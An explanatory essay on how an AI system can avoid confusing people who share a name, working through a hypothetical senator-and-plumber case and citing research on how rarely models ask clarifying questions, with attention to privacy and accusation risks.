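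ORCID gives each researcher a 16-digit number that stays the same when they change their name, employer or field. Researchers register themselves, attach the number to their papers and choose which details to make public. If two chemists called Wei Zhang both use their numbers, software can separate their papers without using either one's age or address. The system is less reliable when researchers forget to add the number to a paper or accidentally register twice.

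Most people are in none of these catalogues. A plumber who has published nothing probably has no heading in a library file and has no reason to register with ORCID. Even if he had an ORCID number, a court report about him would not print it. Wikipedia's hatnotes cannot point to him because the guideline limits them to subjects that Wikipedia covers, "not the World Wide Web". The policy on living people does apply to him if an article mentions him, even in passing.

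Being missing from a catalogue can even make a person more likely to be confused with a namesake. Suppose software tries to link every web page about a person to a catalogue entry, and the only entry under the plumber's name is for a senator. The plumber's page then looks like a page about the senator. The software needs to be able to conclude that a page is about somebody who isn't in the catalogue.

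### A procedure for an assistant

An assistant can borrow from all these systems:

1. **List the candidates.** Search for the name and its common variants, and note each person who seems to have it. Always add one more candidate, a person about whom the search found nothing.
2. **Look for second identifiers in the request.** These may be in an attached file or an earlier message as well as in the question.
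3. **Look for second identifiers in each source.** Assign the source to one candidate, or to nobody if it gives only a name.
4. **Check that every source behind the answer concerns the same person.** If a passage gives only a surname, read the start of the page to see whose surname it is.
5. **Answer, ask or separate the accounts.** Which of these is best depends on how sure the assistant is and what a mistake would cost.

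A conflict between identifiers is usually more informative than a match, because a birth year that differs by twenty years rules a person out, while a matching town may fit dozens of people. Birth years and middle names are also safer to compare than towns or jobs, because people move house and change careers. An old article about a plumber could be about the man who is now a senator.

The choice in the last step can be put as a rough calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, *h* the harm of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

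(1 − p) × h > c

Suppose the assistant's guess about which person the user means is 95 percent likely to be right, and asking takes the user ten seconds. If a wrong answer wastes one minute, the expected loss from guessing is three seconds, so the assistant should answer. If a wrong answer makes an applicant lose a flat and spend 40 hours finding another, the expected loss is two hours, so the assistant should ask. Even if the guess is 99.9 percent likely to be right, the expected loss is 144 seconds, far more than the ten seconds needed to ask. These figures are invented, but they show why a single confidence threshold cannot suit every request.

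Accusations need a stricter rule than other facts. Before an assistant attributes a crime to someone, it should have a reliable source that reports the crime and an identifier that only one person could have, such as a seat in a particular senate. Without such an identifier, it should have two others that match, including one that does not change, and no conflict among the rest. It must also distinguish an arrest from a conviction. If the evidence falls short, the assistant should leave out the accusation rather than add "possibly".

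This rule will sometimes hide a true record, because an assistant that can't link a conviction to the right person will not report it. That is a real loss to a landlord or employer, but they can get the court file, which usually has a birth date.

### Four requests about Hollis Brandreth

Suppose two men are named Hollis Brandreth. One is a 64-year-old Oregon state senator who pleaded guilty to drunk driving in 2018. The other is a 38-year-old plumber in Salem, the state capital, where the senator also works. A search for the name returns the following.

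| Source | What it gives besides the name | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| State senate website | Senator, born 1962, office in Salem | The senator |
| Opening of a 2018 news article | "State Sen.", aged 56, pleaded guilty to drunk driving | The senator |
| A later passage from that article | Surname only, suspended driving licence | The senator, as the opening shows |
| Plumbing firm's website | Plumber, Salem, in business since 2014 | The plumber |
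| Court list from 2021 | Salem, fined for theft | Unknown |

The theft could involve the plumber, the senator or a third Hollis Brandreth. The town does not help because it fits both men the search found.

If a user asks "Who is Hollis Brandreth?", the assistant should describe the senator, since most people who type only the name will mean him. It should begin with a note: "This is about the Oregon state senator. Other people have the same name, so add an age or a job if you mean someone else." It can include the drunk-driving case, which bears on his public role, if it writes "the senator pleaded guilty" instead of "Brandreth pleaded guilty". It should leave out the theft. It also has no reason to list the plumber, who did not ask to appear in answers about a politician.

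**"Hollis Brandreth, a plumber in Salem, wants to rent my flat. Does he have a criminal record?"** The job points to the younger man but does not quite settle it, because Oregon's legislators are part-time and some have other work. The assistant should ask whether the applicant is over 50. If the landlord replies that he is in his thirties, the senator's conviction is irrelevant, and the answer should be:

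> I found a plumbing firm run by someone with this name, but no criminal record that I can link to your applicant. My search may have missed records. Some results for this name are about a state senator in his sixties.

The last sentence is included because the landlord may run a search himself and find the drunk-driving article. This answer omits the theft too, even though the court list gives the right town. The assistant could suggest that the landlord use a screening company, which would have the same duty of accuracy as TransUnion.

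**"Write a 150-word biography from the attached CV."** According to the CV, Brandreth trained as a plumber in 2008 and started his own firm in 2014. The assistant knows whom the biography is about and should write it without asking questions. It does not need a web search, which would mainly add the risk of mixing in facts about the senator. If the user asks for extra material from the web, the assistant should use only pages that match the CV on more than the name and town. The plumbing firm's site qualifies because it gives the same trade and founding year. If the CV also contains a birth date and home address, the assistant can compare the birth date with what it finds, but should print neither.

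**"What was Hollis Brandreth convicted of?"** The wording assumes a conviction, and the user might be thinking of either man. The assistant can answer without asking if it separates them:

> Oregon state senator Hollis Brandreth, born in 1962, pleaded guilty to drunk driving in 2018. The plea does not concern other people with the same name, and I found no conviction that I can link to any of them.

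If the user had asked what the plumber was convicted of, the answer should begin with the last point and then explain that the drunk-driving case was the senator's. A careless assistant would accept the question's assumption that the plumber was convicted and look for a crime that fits.

### Whether models ask

Recent evidence suggests that models seldom ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, May 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some of these involved a shared name, as in "Who is Ben Stone?", which could refer to several unrelated characters. The models nearly always answered. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

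The researchers then asked the same models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Most identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 percent. When explaining the ambiguity, nearly all cited a shared name more often than people did. The models can evidently recognize that people share names, but they do not use this when answering.

Giving the models retrieved Wikipedia passages improved their answers but made them even less likely to ask for clarification and more likely to label a question as clear. Su and Cardie think the models treated the passages as a sign that the question had an answer, rather than using them to look for other meanings. This is a problem for AI summaries, because a search about the plumber that returns five articles about the senator might make a model more confident when it should be less confident.

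These results probably exaggerate the problem in current assistants. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-4.1, and the Claude models were from the 3.5 generation. Every model was also told to answer directly, an instruction that might keep a person from asking questions too. The test used trivia, where a wrong guess hurts nobody, so it does not show what a model would do if a landlord asked about a conviction.

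Su and Cardie suspect that training is partly responsible. Companies train models to produce responses that human raters find helpful, and raters may prefer an answer over a clarifying question. Raters also don't see how a wrong answer harms, for example, a plumber who shares a famous person's name, so their ratings don't account for that harm.

Models can often recognise ambiguity when asked, so a company could add that check as a separate step before the answer. However, most of the models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so the check would raise many false alarms. GPT-4 instead missed most of the ambiguous questions, correctly identifying only 15 to 27 percent of them, compared with roughly 90 percent of the clear ones. When the check flags a question, it would be better to compare sources than to automatically ask the user which person they mean.

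People are not a perfect standard either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models in a joint building task. When an instruction was ambiguous, such as one referring to "the previous one", people rarely asked what it meant. A model in the same position sometimes responded with a question that offered the two possible meanings. In another case, a human builder acted on an ambiguous instruction and later found that much of the work had to be mirrored.

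### What asking costs

Questions delay the answer and can annoy users, but careful wording reduces both problems. A user can answer "Do you mean the Oregon state senator?" in one word, but has to think of a distinguishing detail to answer "Which Hollis Brandreth do you mean?" A landlord who had not heard of the senator also learns from the first question to be careful with search results.

Sometimes an assistant cannot ask which person the user means. An AI summary appears above search results before the user can add anything, and a program that screens 300 job applications overnight has nobody to answer its questions. The assistant can still describe each namesake separately or leave out details it cannot assign to one of them. A screening program could also set the application aside for a person to check, but the employer would have to make sure this happened promptly so that applicants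 with famous namesakes didn't wait longer than others.

Companies can measure how many users abandon a conversation after the assistant asks which person they mean, but they usually can't count the tenants who lost a flat because it didn't ask. They are therefore likely to notice the drawbacks of asking more than the harm of not asking.

### The privacy cost of a second identifier

An assistant can tell two namesakes apart only if it knows something about them, so to avoid attributing a senator's record to a plumber with the same name, it has to collect information about the plumber. A landlord who types in an applicant's birth date discloses it to an AI company, probably without telling the applicant. A company that wanted to prevent every case of mistaken identity might be tempted to build a file on everyone with a common name.

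An assistant can often tell namesakes apart with little personal information. To tell a man of 38 from a man of 64, it needs to know only whether he is over 50. A full birth date would not help further, and it could be stolen. If eight people have the name, three yes-or-no questions can in theory separate them, provided that each answer halves the list. A single question about occupation may be enough. The assistant should therefore compare the candidates first, ask for the least revealing detail that separates them, and discard it after the match.

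Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons limits editors to the year of birth if the subject objects to the full date or is barely notable. It also forbids them to list home addresses or take birth dates from public records. These limits make some namesakes harder to tell apart, but they are meant to protect people from identity theft. Unlike an encyclopedia, an assistant can use a detail to check a source without including that detail in its answer.

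A clarifying question can reveal where a private person lives, which is especially dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner. If the assistant replied to a name alone with "Do you mean the accountant in Leeds or the nurse in Hull?", it would reveal both women's towns to anyone who asked. A question or hatnote should describe only the well-known bearer of the name and refer to everyone else as "someone else".

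People could register themselves, as researchers do with ORCID, and publish just enough to show that they are not their namesake. The plumber might add the line "Not the state senator" to his firm's website. That would probably help, because software that retrieved the page would have an explicit statement that the two men are different. But it would have the same drawback as the corrected summaries about Ashley MacIsaac, and the plumber would have to do this because of someone else's conviction.
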